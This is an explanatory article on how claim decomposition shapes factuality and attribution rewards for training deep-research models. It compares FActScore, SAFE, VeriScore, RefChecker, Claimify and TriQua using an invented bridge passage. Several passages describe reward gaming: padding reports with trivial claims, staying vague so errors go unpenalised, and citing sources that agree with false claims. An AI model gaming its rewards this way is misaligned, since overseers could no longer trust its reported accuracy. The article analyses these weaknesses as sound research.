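# How splitting reports into atomic claims shapes factuality and attribution rewards

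## From a written report to a reward

Deep research systems use language models to search for sources, read them and write long reports with citations. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a text, a scoring program gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The scoring program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code to test it, but it has no comparable check for a report on a country's pension system. Instead, a program usually splits the report into short statements, looks for evidence on each one, judges the statement against that evidence, and computes the reward from the judgments.

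A claim is a statement that a checker takes from a report and judges separately, and an atomic claim should carry only one piece of information. The decomposer is the model or program that splits the report into claims. The verifier is the model that judges whether evidence supports a claim. The writer is the language model being trained.

Training on mathematics and code does not seem to make models more truthful. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which reason at length before they answer, on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. On average, DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the long reasoning, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points higher than that of its counterpart, Qwen-2.5-32B. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning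 had concentrated on logical tasks and neglected facts.

### One verdict for a whole report

The simplest reward would be a single true-or-false judgement of the entire text, but long texts nearly always mix true and false claims. The claim-by-claim approach began with *FActScore*, in which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break biographies written by three AI systems into single facts and check them against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts in eight sentences, and 40% of its sentences combined supported and unsupported information. In the paper's opening illustration, evidence supports two thirds of the facts in one biography and a tenth of those in another. A rule that requires full support gives both zero. Adding a "partly supported" label doesn't fix this well, because its meaning is subjective and annotators may disagree on when to use it.

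Length makes this worse. Suppose a writer gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently of the others. A text of 35 claims then has about a 17% chance of being flawless, and a report of 200 claims has about a one in 28,500 chance. Almost every report of that length would get a reward of zero, so the reward would hardly change if the writer improved from 70% to 95% correct.

One exception is *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), which successfully trained models on a single all-or-nothing verdict per response. The verifier compares the whole response with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. In long-form writing, this cut the hallucination rate from 76.2% to 45.8%, compared with 51.7% for a reward built from claim counts. The rule is lenient because it doesn't penalize claims the documents don't address, which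 probably keeps enough responses above zero for training to work. The result may not carry over to research reports, which are many times longer and so have far more room for a contradiction. The team still had to split responses into claims to measure the hallucination rate in long texts.

### Split, retrieve, verify, combine

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes the standard procedure as decomposition, retrieval and verification, after which a formula turns the verdicts into a score. In one of its examples, the decomposer extracts the claim that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California from a longer text. The claim has to make sense on its own, so it names Huang where the text may have had only "he".

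The next step is to gather evidence for each claim. VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results. FActScore searches Wikipedia, and some rewards use only the pages that the report cites.

The verifier then reads the claim together with the evidence and reaches one of three verdicts. The evidence supports the claim if it confirms the founder, the year and the place, and contradicts the claim if it conflicts with any of these. Otherwise the claim remains unsettled, for instance because the results confirm Huang and the year but don't mention California, or because they conflict with one another. When human annotators judged 320 claims this way, they marked only 9 as contradicted, so Song and colleagues merged contradicted and unsettled claims into one category, "unsupported". Many later systems do the same.

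Finally, a formula combines the verdicts. The simplest formula calculates the share of claims that the evidence supports. Others weight the verdicts differently or add a bonus for detail.

In this arrangement, the verifier usually sees the claim and the evidence but not the report. If the decomposer skips a sentence, no later step recovers it, and if it distorts one, the verifier judges a claim that isn't in the report. The same list of claims may also feed several rewards. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training models for legal and other professional research, describes a system that extracts claims once per report, because extraction is resource-intensive, and uses the list to check both support and relevance to the question. A bad split in that system therefore affects both scores.

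This procedure was long too slow for live training. The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per response, and human checking in the FActScore study cost about $4 per biography. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran the extraction, searching and verification in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds, which made it practical to score text while the model was still learning from it.

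### Precision and recall

Factual precision is S/T, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims counted. If evidence supports 45 of the 60 claims in a report, the report's precision is 0.75.

In using this fraction, Min and colleagues assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions fairly well. A report on a contested policy question, checked against the open web, may violate all three. The equal-weight assumption matters most for splitting, because it gives a sentence that yields five claims five times the influence of a sentence that yields one, regardless of how important each sentence is to the reader.

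Precision also doesn't measure what a report leaves out. A writer can score perfectly with a single correct fact, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that this is much easier than writing fifty facts without an error. Min and colleagues give the example of a short, accurate biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen.

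Recall is the share of the facts belonging in a good answer that the report contains. It is hard to measure because, for most questions, nobody can list every fact an ideal report would include, as *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains. That paper avoids the problem by studying tasks where the input supplies the list of claims, unlike research questions, so the evaluator can count how many of them appear in the output.

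One way out is to set a target number K of supported claims. Recall is then S/K, with a ceiling of 1, and the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R gives a combined score:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If K = 20, a cautious report with 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1@K is 0.67. A fuller report with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is 0.89. Precision alone would rank the cautious report higher.

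For each type of task, Song and colleagues set K at the median number of claims in the responses of the models under test. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) call this kind of target brittle. The criticism is fair because the number of facts an answer needs depends on the question and the detail requested, and the number of claims the tested models typically make is poor evidence of either. Such a target also rewards any supported claim, whether or not the answer needs it. Jafari and colleagues instead retrieve documents on the question, extract facts from them, rank the facts by importance and count how many the response covers.

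Length and completeness were only loosely related in these results. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the reference list and reached 44.4% recall with 28.6% precision. GPT-4o mini made about five claims per reference fact and reached nearly the same recall, 42.6%, with 38.6% precision. However, the reference lists averaged only 7 to 11 facts, depending on the question set, and could include only what the search had found, so they are a weak test of completeness for a report of several thousand words.

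### How the number trains a writer

For each question, the writer produces a group of reports, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each report's reward to get that report's advantage. Training then adjusts the writer to make reports with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used in both of the training studies described above, and *Thomson* uses a close relative. The absolute level of the reward hardly matters. If all the reports in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the writer learns nothing from that question, even if all the reports are excellent or all are dreadful.

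Small gaps in reward, however, can have as much effect as large ones, because many versions of the method, including Thomson's, also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four reports with rewards of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86 then receive advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four reports with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 receive the same advantages, even though their rewards are spread ten times as widely.

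A change in how claims are counted can therefore reverse whether training makes a report more or less likely. In a group of eight reports with an average precision of 0.83, a report with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.80, which is below average, so training makes it less likely. If the decomposer splits one of that report's supported sentences into four claims instead of one, the score becomes 11 out of 13, or 0.85. This is above the group average, even after the average rises slightly, so training makes the same text more likely.

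### Factuality rewards and attribution rewards

Rewards also differ in where the evidence comes from. A factuality reward depends on whether claims agree with evidence the checker gathers itself. In the reward used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, for example, the checker runs its own web searches, and the writer's choice of sources doesn't affect the reward.

An attribution reward depends on whether the sources a report cites support its claims. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) lists faithful citation among the active targets of reinforcement learning. For example, the citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, uses a model to judge each claim against the snippets cited for it. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. A factual statement that needs a citation scores zero for support, while a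 transition or summary loses nothing. For such a reward, the decomposer has to record each claim's citations as well as its content.

Reward names in the literature can be misleading. *Thomson* has a reward called "factuality", but it compares claims with the documents cited in the same paragraph, so it is an attribution reward in the terms used here.

A claim can be false but supported by its citation, or true but unsupported. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a correct claim and a plausible false one whose citation supported it equally well. They then replaced a growing share of the correct claims with the false ones. The citation check from DeepResearch Bench, an established test for research agents, gave the same score at every level of corruption because every false claim had a source that agreed with it. Their own measure, which searches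 the web independently, fell roughly in line with the rise in errors. The experiment shows that an attribution check can miss such errors, but not how often they occur in real reports. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent can score well for faithfulness to its sources while citing the wrong ones.

A system can also be relatively factual while citing few sources. Of three open-source research agents that Ben Avraham and colleagues tested, Smolagents Open Deep Research had the highest factuality score, 58.15 out of 100, but a citation score of 4.78, mainly because it rarely attached a source to a claim. In the older FActScore data, Perplexity's search-based system gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation barely indicated whether a sentence was true.

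An evaluator can also use both kinds of evidence. The checker in *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing research reports, reads the cited pages first and searches further only if necessary.

### The Kelvane Bridge

Later sections apply different methods to one short passage about an invented bridge:

> The Kelvane Bridge opened in 1932. It was designed by Ingrid Moe, who later ran the city planning office, and cost 4.2 million kroner. Many residents consider it the finest crossing in the country. It may be replaced by 2035.

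The opening date, designer and cost are correct, and sources confirm them. The claim that Moe ran the city planning office is false, but no source mentions it, so a verifier will find no evidence for or against it. The third sentence reports an opinion, and the fourth is a hedged forecast. There are several defensible ways to split, check and count these four sentences, and they give the passage very different scores.

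## How the main systems extract claims

Five published systems would extract between one and eight claims from the Kelvane Bridge passage. All five prompt a language model, usually with a few worked examples. They differ in how much text they give the model at once, what content they tell it to leave out, and what form a claim takes. They were also designed for different texts, from short biographies to long answers drawn from web searches. Their designers checked different things against human judgement, so the published accuracy figures are hard to compare.

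### FActScore: every fact in every sentence

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies and had three AI systems each write about the same 183 people. A program splits each biography into sentences and sends them one at a time to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The prompt contains a one-line instruction, "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts", and eight example sentences that people have already split. It doesn't define an independent fact, so only the examples show the model how small a fact should be.

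The examples show the model how to split sentences very finely. One example sentence describes Michael Collins, born on October 31, 1930, as a retired American astronaut and test pilot who was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. The sample answer lists eight facts, and three of them overlap: Collins was the command module pilot, he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, and he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If he had never held that post, one mistake would count as three false facts. Another example, about a music producer, lists separately that he worked with Taylor Swift and that Taylor Swift is an artist.

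InstructGPT gets only one sentence at a time, so it can't replace "he" with a name, and many facts are worded like "He is a producer." This does little harm in FActScore because the automatic checker searches only the Wikipedia page of the biography's subject.

Human annotators then revised the lists. They split InstructGPT's facts further in 18% of cases, where they were too coarse, and merged them in 34%, where they were too fine. A second set of annotators labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A fact could be irrelevant because it had nothing to do with the person or because it elaborated on an earlier error. For instance, one biography wrongly gave the singer Ylona Garcia a role in a programme, so the further fact that the programme is a TV show was irrelevant. Irrelevant facts made up roughly 10% to 16% of each AI system's output. They stayed in the denominator,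 so they lowered the score as much as errors did.

Two annotators labelled the same facts for a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which AI system had written the text. Because both worked from the same list of facts, their agreement is little evidence of whether two people would split a sentence in the same way.

Min and colleagues also built a fully automatic version. For each of the three AI systems, at least one variant came within two percentage points of the human score, but no single variant did so for all three. The variant that missed ChatGPT's score by 0.4 points missed Perplexity's by 9.9. These errors are differences between averages over many biographies, in which wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out. They may not cancel out within a single report, and a training reward has to rank individual reports. When the same variant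 had to identify individual unsupported facts in lists that people had prepared, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70.5% for ChatGPT and 53.3% for Perplexity.

The evidence beyond biographies is limited. In a trial on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, the automatic score was 73.6% and the human score was 66.2%.

### SAFE: split, rewrite, filter

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They wanted to check answers on many subjects, so they wrote the LongFact questions, which span 38 topics, and took their evidence from Google instead of one Wikipedia page. An open search makes pronouns a serious problem, because "He is a producer" is useless as a query. As Song and colleagues describe it, SAFE deals with this in three steps:

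1. The model splits each sentence using FActScore's prompt, to which Wei and colleagues added only a short description of the task.
2. The model goes through the resulting facts one by one and replaces vague references, with the whole answer as context.
3. The model goes through them again and judges whether each is relevant enough to check. The program drops the rest.

FActScore extracts "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. SAFE's second step should replace "His" with Flaherty's name.

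*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) replicated the search that Wei and colleagues run after extracting claims. The model writes a query for each claim, reads the results and refines the query, making five searches in total and keeping the top three results from each. Wei and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model, according to *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark.

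Rewriting and filtering each claim separately is slow. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE with GPT-4 and without parallel processing, 100 claims took 35 minutes. They also found that the relevance check often removes relevant claims.

A deeper weakness is that SAFE kept examples written for biographies. From a sentence about Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, it extracted four claims: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. From other texts it extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better."

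Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human judgement only on FActScore's biographies, as Song and colleagues point out, so most of the 38 topics went untested. Metropolitansky and Larson describe the SAFE verifier's agreement with human annotators as strong and reuse its prompt. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports still higher agreement for a rival method, BAFE, which makes one search per fact and reads the first five results. In one of the paper's case studies, SAFE's five searches returned repetitive snippets, which led the verifier to the wrong conclusion that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. These results all concern the verdicts, and the best evidence about the quality of SAFE's claims comes from comparisons with later extractors.

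### VeriScore: verifiable claims only

Song and colleagues built VeriScore because FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions, examples and hypotheticals. They define a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, including the details of time, place or circumstance that identify it. VeriScore therefore keeps the statement about Jensen Huang founding NVIDIA as one claim, with its year and place, while FActScore's examples would lead a model to split it into several.

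The decomposer still processes the text one sentence at a time, but the model also sees up to three sentences before that sentence and one after it. If the text answers a question, the program puts the question first. For other texts, it adds the opening sentence of any paragraph longer than five sentences, because writers often give a full name once and then assume readers remember it. The model may use this context only to fill in missing references, so it extracts and rewrites claims in a single step.

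The instructions are much more detailed than FActScore's. The model must leave out stories, personal experiences, hypotheticals, opinions, suggestions, advice and instructions. It must use names instead of pronouns, add times and places where needed, and keep each claim to one sentence with at most one embedded clause. If nothing in the sentence qualifies, it writes "No verifiable claim." The prompt for answers to questions has 10 worked examples, and the prompt for other texts has 13. One example sentence quotes the basketball player Kevin Garnett as saying that you can't get your youth back, then speculates about how NBA history might have been different. The only claim extracted in the example is that Garnett said you can't get your youth back.

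But VeriScore doesn't always produce larger claims. In another example, a sentence about the "large, starchy, sweet-tasting tuberous roots" of the sweet potato becomes five claims, one for each adjective and one for the use of the roots as a vegetable. When sentences are split this way, each checkable adjective a writer adds produces another claim.

Song and colleagues first tested the filter by counting verifiable claims in texts by GPT-4. They found 2.31 per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books, 2.08 in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

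Song and colleagues then asked three annotators to compare VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 passages from eight sources. The annotators preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgements, and all three agreed on 99 of the passages. The design favoured VeriScore in several ways. Song and colleagues asked the annotators to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for. They also ran SAFE without its relevance check, to save time and money. The passages included fiction and personal anecdotes, on which a system that extracts everything is bound to do badly. The result for biographies is more persuasive, because the annotators still clearly preferred VeriScore even though SAFE's examples suit biographies.

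Prompting GPT-4 is expensive, so the VeriScore team also trained a smaller open model, Mistral 7B, on about 95,000 examples of GPT-4's extractions. On 300 test sentences, the two models' outputs were identical 43.7% of the time. Many differences were only in word order, but Mistral sometimes dropped a qualifying word or joined facts that GPT-4 had separated. The two versions of VeriScore can therefore extract different numbers of claims from the same report.

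### RefChecker: subject, relation, object

*RefChecker* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) represents each claim as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as ("Optimus", "under development by", "Tesla, Inc."). It uses this fixed form because there is no clear rule for how much a claim written as a short sentence should contain, which makes it hard to write good examples for a decomposer and easy for claims to overlap.

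The model receives the question and the entire response in one call and returns a list of triples. Its instructions are to extract claims regardless of whether they are true. This is a useful precaution, since a model that corrected an error during extraction would prevent the verifier from detecting it. The prompt includes only two worked examples. The first turns two sentences about Tesla's Optimus robot into seven triples. In the second, the response is just "11 years", and the model has to infer from the question that this is how long Andre Weiss spent at a university.

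The prompt does not exclude opinions or forecasts. The triple format also has no separate field for a date or a condition. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this with the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

RefChecker is designed for answers to questions, with or without documents to draw on, and for summaries and information extraction. These texts are much shorter than research reports. Llama 2's responses, for example, averaged 150 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Seven models each answered 300 prompts, and six annotators judged about 11,000 triples from their responses against reference texts as supported, contradicted or unsettled. Two annotators judged 23% of the triples and agreed on 95% of those. Annotators could also reject a triple that misrepresented the response.

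Hu and colleagues also tested the extraction directly. Reviewers read 30 responses and looked for triples that were unfaithful to the text and for facts that the model had missed. With GPT-4 as the decomposer, 98.2% of the triples were faithful, and the triples covered 92.2% of the facts. Claude 2 did about as well, with 97.4% and 94.5%, while the open model Mixtral reached only 87.6% and 85.5%. Thirty responses are too few to rank GPT-4 against Claude 2, but the results suggest that the choice of model matters.

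The full RefChecker system also tracked human judgement better than its rivals did. For answers written without documents, the share of claims it marked as unsupported had a correlation of 0.84 with the share that humans marked, against 0.43 for FActScore. Triples may explain only part of this gap. RefChecker used stronger models than FActScore, and the humans judged triples extracted by Claude 2, which also extracted the triples in the system that scored 0.84. But a version of RefChecker built from small open models still reached 0.76, so stronger models can't explain the whole gap.

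### Claimify: declining ambiguous sentences

The systems described so far assume that the model can work out what a sentence means. Metropolitansky and Larson, of Microsoft Research, dropped that assumption in Claimify, which they designed for long answers to questions. Claimify splits the answer into sentences and processes each one in three stages.

In the first stage, selection, the model reads the sentence together with the question and up to five sentences on either side. It discards the sentence if nothing in it is verifiable, and otherwise removes the unverifiable parts. For example, if a sentence says an explosion spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, the model removes "mind blowing" but keeps the number. The model runs this stage three times, and the sentence moves to the next stage if at least two attempts find verifiable content.

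The second stage, disambiguation, looks for words with no clear referent, like "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows more than one reading. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." Both companies may have made progress in both fields, or each may have made progress in one. The model decides whether a group of readers who had seen the question and the preceding sentences would probably agree on the meaning. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. If not, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Again, two of three attempts have to succeed.

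Leaving out ambiguous statements is sensible in fact-checking because it avoids judging something the author never said. In a training reward, it could create a loophole, because a false statement would not be penalized if it were ambiguous enough.

In the final stage, decomposition, the model writes a fully clarified version of the sentence and then lists its separate claims. It must preserve attributions, so if the text reports that John highlights the importance of something, the claim must also be about what John highlights. The model may put inferred context in brackets to separate it from what the sentence states outright, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

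Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators, including one of the paper's authors, marked which of the 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, and two of them read nearly every sentence. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then ran several extractors on the same answers, all using GPT-4o. The table gives their results for three of these extractors, with claims per answer calculated from the totals.

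| | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 24,185 | 7,475 | 12,533 |
| Claims per answer | 61 | 19 | 32 |
| Factual sentences that yielded a claim | 99.5% | 67.8% | 93.9% |
| Non-factual sentences that yielded none | 6.5% | 97.9% | 88.3% |
| Claims that the text entails | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |

SAFE found more than three times as many claims as VeriScore in the same answers. It extracted claims from nearly every sentence, factual or not, while VeriScore extracted none from about a third of the factual ones. GPT-4o judged nearly all the claims from all three systems faithful to the text, and when the researchers labelled 80 claims themselves, they disagreed with it on five. The difference in numbers therefore comes mainly from what each system extracted and how finely it split it.

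Claimify's lead in picking out factual sentences is less impressive than it looks. The annotators' guidelines and Claimify's prompt share many examples, so Claimify had much the same instructions as the people who supplied the correct answers. One of the annotators was also an author, and settled the disagreements between them. The comparison left out sentences that Claimify had declined as ambiguous, but this can't have made much difference. Those sentences and invalid ones, such as fragments and reference entries, together made up 9% of the total, and the invalid ones alone were about 8%. Metropolitansky and Larson describe SAFE's splitting and rewriting prompts but not its relevance check, which would have shortened SAFE's list of claims.

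### Five readings of the Kelvane Bridge passage

As an illustration, we applied each system's published instructions and examples to the passage by hand to produce the next table. A real model might split the sentences somewhat differently. We assumed that the question was a general request for information about the bridge. As before, evidence supports only the opening date, the designer and the cost.

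| System | Claims | Supported claims / all claims |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | (1) The Kelvane Bridge opened in 1932. (2) It was designed by Ingrid Moe. (3) Ingrid Moe later ran the city planning office. (4) It cost 4.2 million kroner. (5) Many residents consider it the finest crossing. (6) Many residents consider it the finest crossing in the country. (7) It may be replaced. (8) It may be replaced by 2035. | 3/8 = 0.38 |
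| SAFE | The same eight, with "the Kelvane Bridge" for "it". The relevance check might remove (3). | 3/8 = 0.38, or 3/7 = 0.43 |
| VeriScore | (1) The Kelvane Bridge opened in 1932. (2) The Kelvane Bridge was designed by Ingrid Moe. (3) Ingrid Moe ran the city planning office after designing the Kelvane Bridge. (4) The Kelvane Bridge cost 4.2 million kroner. | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| RefChecker | (1) (Kelvane Bridge, opened in, 1932) (2) (Kelvane Bridge, designed by, Ingrid Moe) (3) (Ingrid Moe, later ran, city planning office) (4) (Kelvane Bridge, cost, 4.2 million kroner) (5) (many residents, consider finest crossing in the country, Kelvane Bridge) (6) (Kelvane Bridge, may be replaced by, 2035) | 3/6 = 0.50 |
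| Claimify | VeriScore's four, and (5) Many residents consider the Kelvane Bridge the finest crossing in the country. On a strict reading, only (1). | 3/5 = 0.60, or 1/1 = 1.00 |

In VeriScore's list, the false statement about Moe's later career accounts for the entire loss. In FActScore's list, it accounts for only one of the five unsupported claims. The other four come from the opinion and the forecast, which each appear twice because the model follows examples that state a fact first without its qualifier and then with it.

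Claimify's result depends on how strictly the model treats ambiguity. Its selection prompt keeps a sentence about what some economists anticipate, so it would probably keep the residents' opinion too. The prompt treats statements about what "could" happen as speculation, so it would drop the forecast. But the passage doesn't identify the city or country. If the model labels this as an ambiguity that readers couldn't agree on, Claimify drops the second and third sentences. That removes the designer, the cost and the false statement, leaving a perfect score based on a single claim.

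### From evaluation to training

All five systems began as ways to evaluate finished text, and researchers still use them that way, often with altered parts. *FactAlign* (2024), a method for training models to be more factual, evaluates its results with a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google. This version's counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with those of the original SAFE at 0.93 and 0.82. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

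A faster version of VeriScore, built by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, has also become a training reward. VeriScore suits this use better than SAFE because it extracts and rewrites claims in one step, isn't limited to biographies, and leaves out most content that evidence could never confirm or refute. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster measure that uses the same definition of a verifiable claim, also cites VeriScore's wider range of subjects as the reason for building on it.

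The original version would have been too expensive for training. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to evaluate 400 GPT-4o responses, or about $2.60 each. At that price, scoring eight reports on each of 100 questions, which might be a single training step, would cost more than $2,000. Their trained Mistral extractor removed the fees but took about four hours to extract claims from 400 responses on one GPU without parallel processing.

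Speed doesn't fix VeriScore's omissions. An evaluation that misses a third of the factual sentences may still rank models correctly if it misses similar sentences from each. But in training, a sentence that yields no claim doesn't affect the reward for factual precision, so the model gets no direct signal about whether the sentence is true. If VeriScore skipped the same share of factual sentences in research reports as it did in the Copilot answers, about a third of them would provide no such signal.

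## How finely to split

The first two sentences of the Kelvane Bridge passage contain no opinions or forecasts and only one false statement, that Ingrid Moe later ran the city planning office. Their score still depends heavily on granularity, the amount of information one claim may hold.

| Unit | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | (1) The Kelvane Bridge opened in 1932. (2) Ingrid Moe, who later ran the city planning office, designed it, and it cost 4.2 million kroner. | 1/2 = 0.50 |
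| Atomic claim | (1) The bridge opened in 1932. (2) Ingrid Moe designed it. (3) Moe later ran the city planning office. (4) It cost 4.2 million kroner. | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Atomic claim, with trivial claims | The same four, and (5) The Kelvane Bridge is a bridge. (6) Ingrid Moe was a designer. | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Every row has the same text and the same error. One false claim among T claims lowers the score by 1/T, so the error about Moe lowers it by 1/2, 1/4 or 1/6. Trained writers can raise their scores by adding trivial claims like the last two.

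Finer splitting doesn't always raise the score, because it can turn one error into several false claims. Suppose the passage said that Moe ran the planning office from 1940 to 1951, but she never worked there. A decomposer that lists the job, the starting year and the final year separately produces three false claims alongside the three true ones, and the score falls to 0.50. The score depends on whether the decomposer cuts the true or the false parts into more pieces.

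Scoring by sentence is harsh because sentences usually hold several facts, and one wrong fact makes the whole sentence count as wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people label errors in summaries, used a language model with FActScore's prompt to split about 10,000 summary sentences into claims. The average was 4.7 claims per sentence in one dataset and 5.0 in another. If a writer gets each fact right with probability p, independently of the others, a sentence with k facts is entirely correct with probability p^k. With five facts per sentence, a writer that gets 95% of its facts right scores 0.95 by atomic claim but 0.77 by sentence. At 90%, the scores are 0.90 and 0.59.

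Training compares reports on the same question, so a uniform drop in scores would do little harm. But granularity can also change which report scores higher. For example, two reports might each have four sentences with three facts per sentence. Report A has three errors, all in one sentence, and report B has two errors in different sentences. B scores higher if each atomic claim is scored separately (10/12 against 9/12), but A scores higher if each sentence is scored as a whole (3/4 against 2/4). If the two reports were in the same training group, the choice of unit would determine which one training made more likely.

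### TriQua: scoring the details separately

VeriScore keeps a date or place inside the claim it belongs to. This helps the verifier find the right evidence, but one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes keeping the details attached but scoring them separately. It writes each fact as a subject-relation-object triple, as RefChecker does, and adds qualifiers where the triple needs a time, place, condition, cause or source.

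Their main example is a text of two sentences. The first places France in Europe, and the second puts its population in 2026 at 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. VeriScore extracts one claim from each sentence. If the year is wrong and everything else is right, the second claim fails and the score is 1/2. TriQua also extracts two facts, but counts four units:

1. France is located in Europe.
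2. France has a population of 64.5 million.
3. The figure is for 2026.
4. The figure excludes overseas departments.

Only the third unit fails, so the score is 3/4.

RefChecker splits the same text into four triples and could also score 3/4. But its verifier would have to judge the bare triple that France has a population of 64.5 million. If the evidence gave only a total that included the overseas departments, the verifier could reject this triple too, lowering the score to 2/4.

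TriQua avoids that problem by keeping the parts together until after verification. It joins the triple and its qualifiers into one search query, and the verifier judges them as one fact. If the evidence doesn't support the fact, the verifier marks which words are wrong, and the program counts the triple or qualifier containing those words as unsupported. It then removes duplicates and divides the number of supported triples and qualifiers by the total.

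Removing duplicates matters because the same qualifier often attaches to several facts. From a sentence about Ronaldo winning two cups at Corinthians, TriQua may extract one fact for each cup and attach "played for Corinthians" to both. That makes four units for three pieces of information, so the program counts the repeated qualifier once.

Partial credit makes sense for a small error in a date, but it can be too generous when the qualifier is essential to the claim. Suppose a report says that a drug reduces deaths among patients under 50, but the trial found this only among patients over 70. If the verifier marks only the age group as wrong, the report still gets credit for saying that the drug reduces deaths. It is also unclear what the verifier should mark when evidence is missing and no particular word is wrong.

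Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. The table shows the results with Qwen3.5-397B as both decomposer and verifier. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and Spearman correlation measures how similarly they rank the biographies. The last column gives the average distance from the human score, in percentage points.

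| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.893 | 0.873 | 8.21 |
| TriQua, one verdict per fact | 0.882 | 0.862 | 9.20 |
| TriQua, duplicates kept | 0.891 | 0.868 | 8.50 |
| VeriScore | 0.878 | 0.858 | 8.95 |
| RefChecker | 0.892 | 0.879 | 8.47 |

In the second row, a triple and its qualifiers count as a single claim, much as in VeriScore. Scoring them separately reduced the average error with all five models tested, and so did removing duplicates.

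These results are weaker support for TriQua as a training reward than they seem. The human score is the share of atomic facts that annotators marked as supported, which favors methods that count small units over those that count larger claims. TriQua had the lowest average error with every model, but RefChecker ranked the biographies more accurately with three of the five models. Ranking matters more than average error in training. However, a reward has to rank several reports on the same question, and this test ranked biographies of different people.

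The quality of the extracted facts is more encouraging. Two language models judged whether the text entailed each fact and whether the fact made sense on its own. TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker all did well on both measures for biographies. On 200 longer GPT-4 answers to LongFact questions, the two judges rated 98.5% and 98.1% of TriQua's facts as entailed by the text, compared with 97.0% and 95.7% of VeriScore's and 92.9% and 90.6% of RefChecker's. VeriScore's facts more often made sense on their own (98.0% and 96.8%, against 95.4% and 94.2% for TriQua), but Liu and colleagues noticed that this was sometimes because VeriScore had added information that wasn't in the text. The two judges agreed only moderately on which facts were faulty, so small differences between the methods mean little.

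### Whether splitting makes verdicts more accurate

Splitting could also help if verifiers judge short claims more reliably than long ones. However, *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) compared units ranging from whole documents to parts of sentences and found that finer splitting was not always better.

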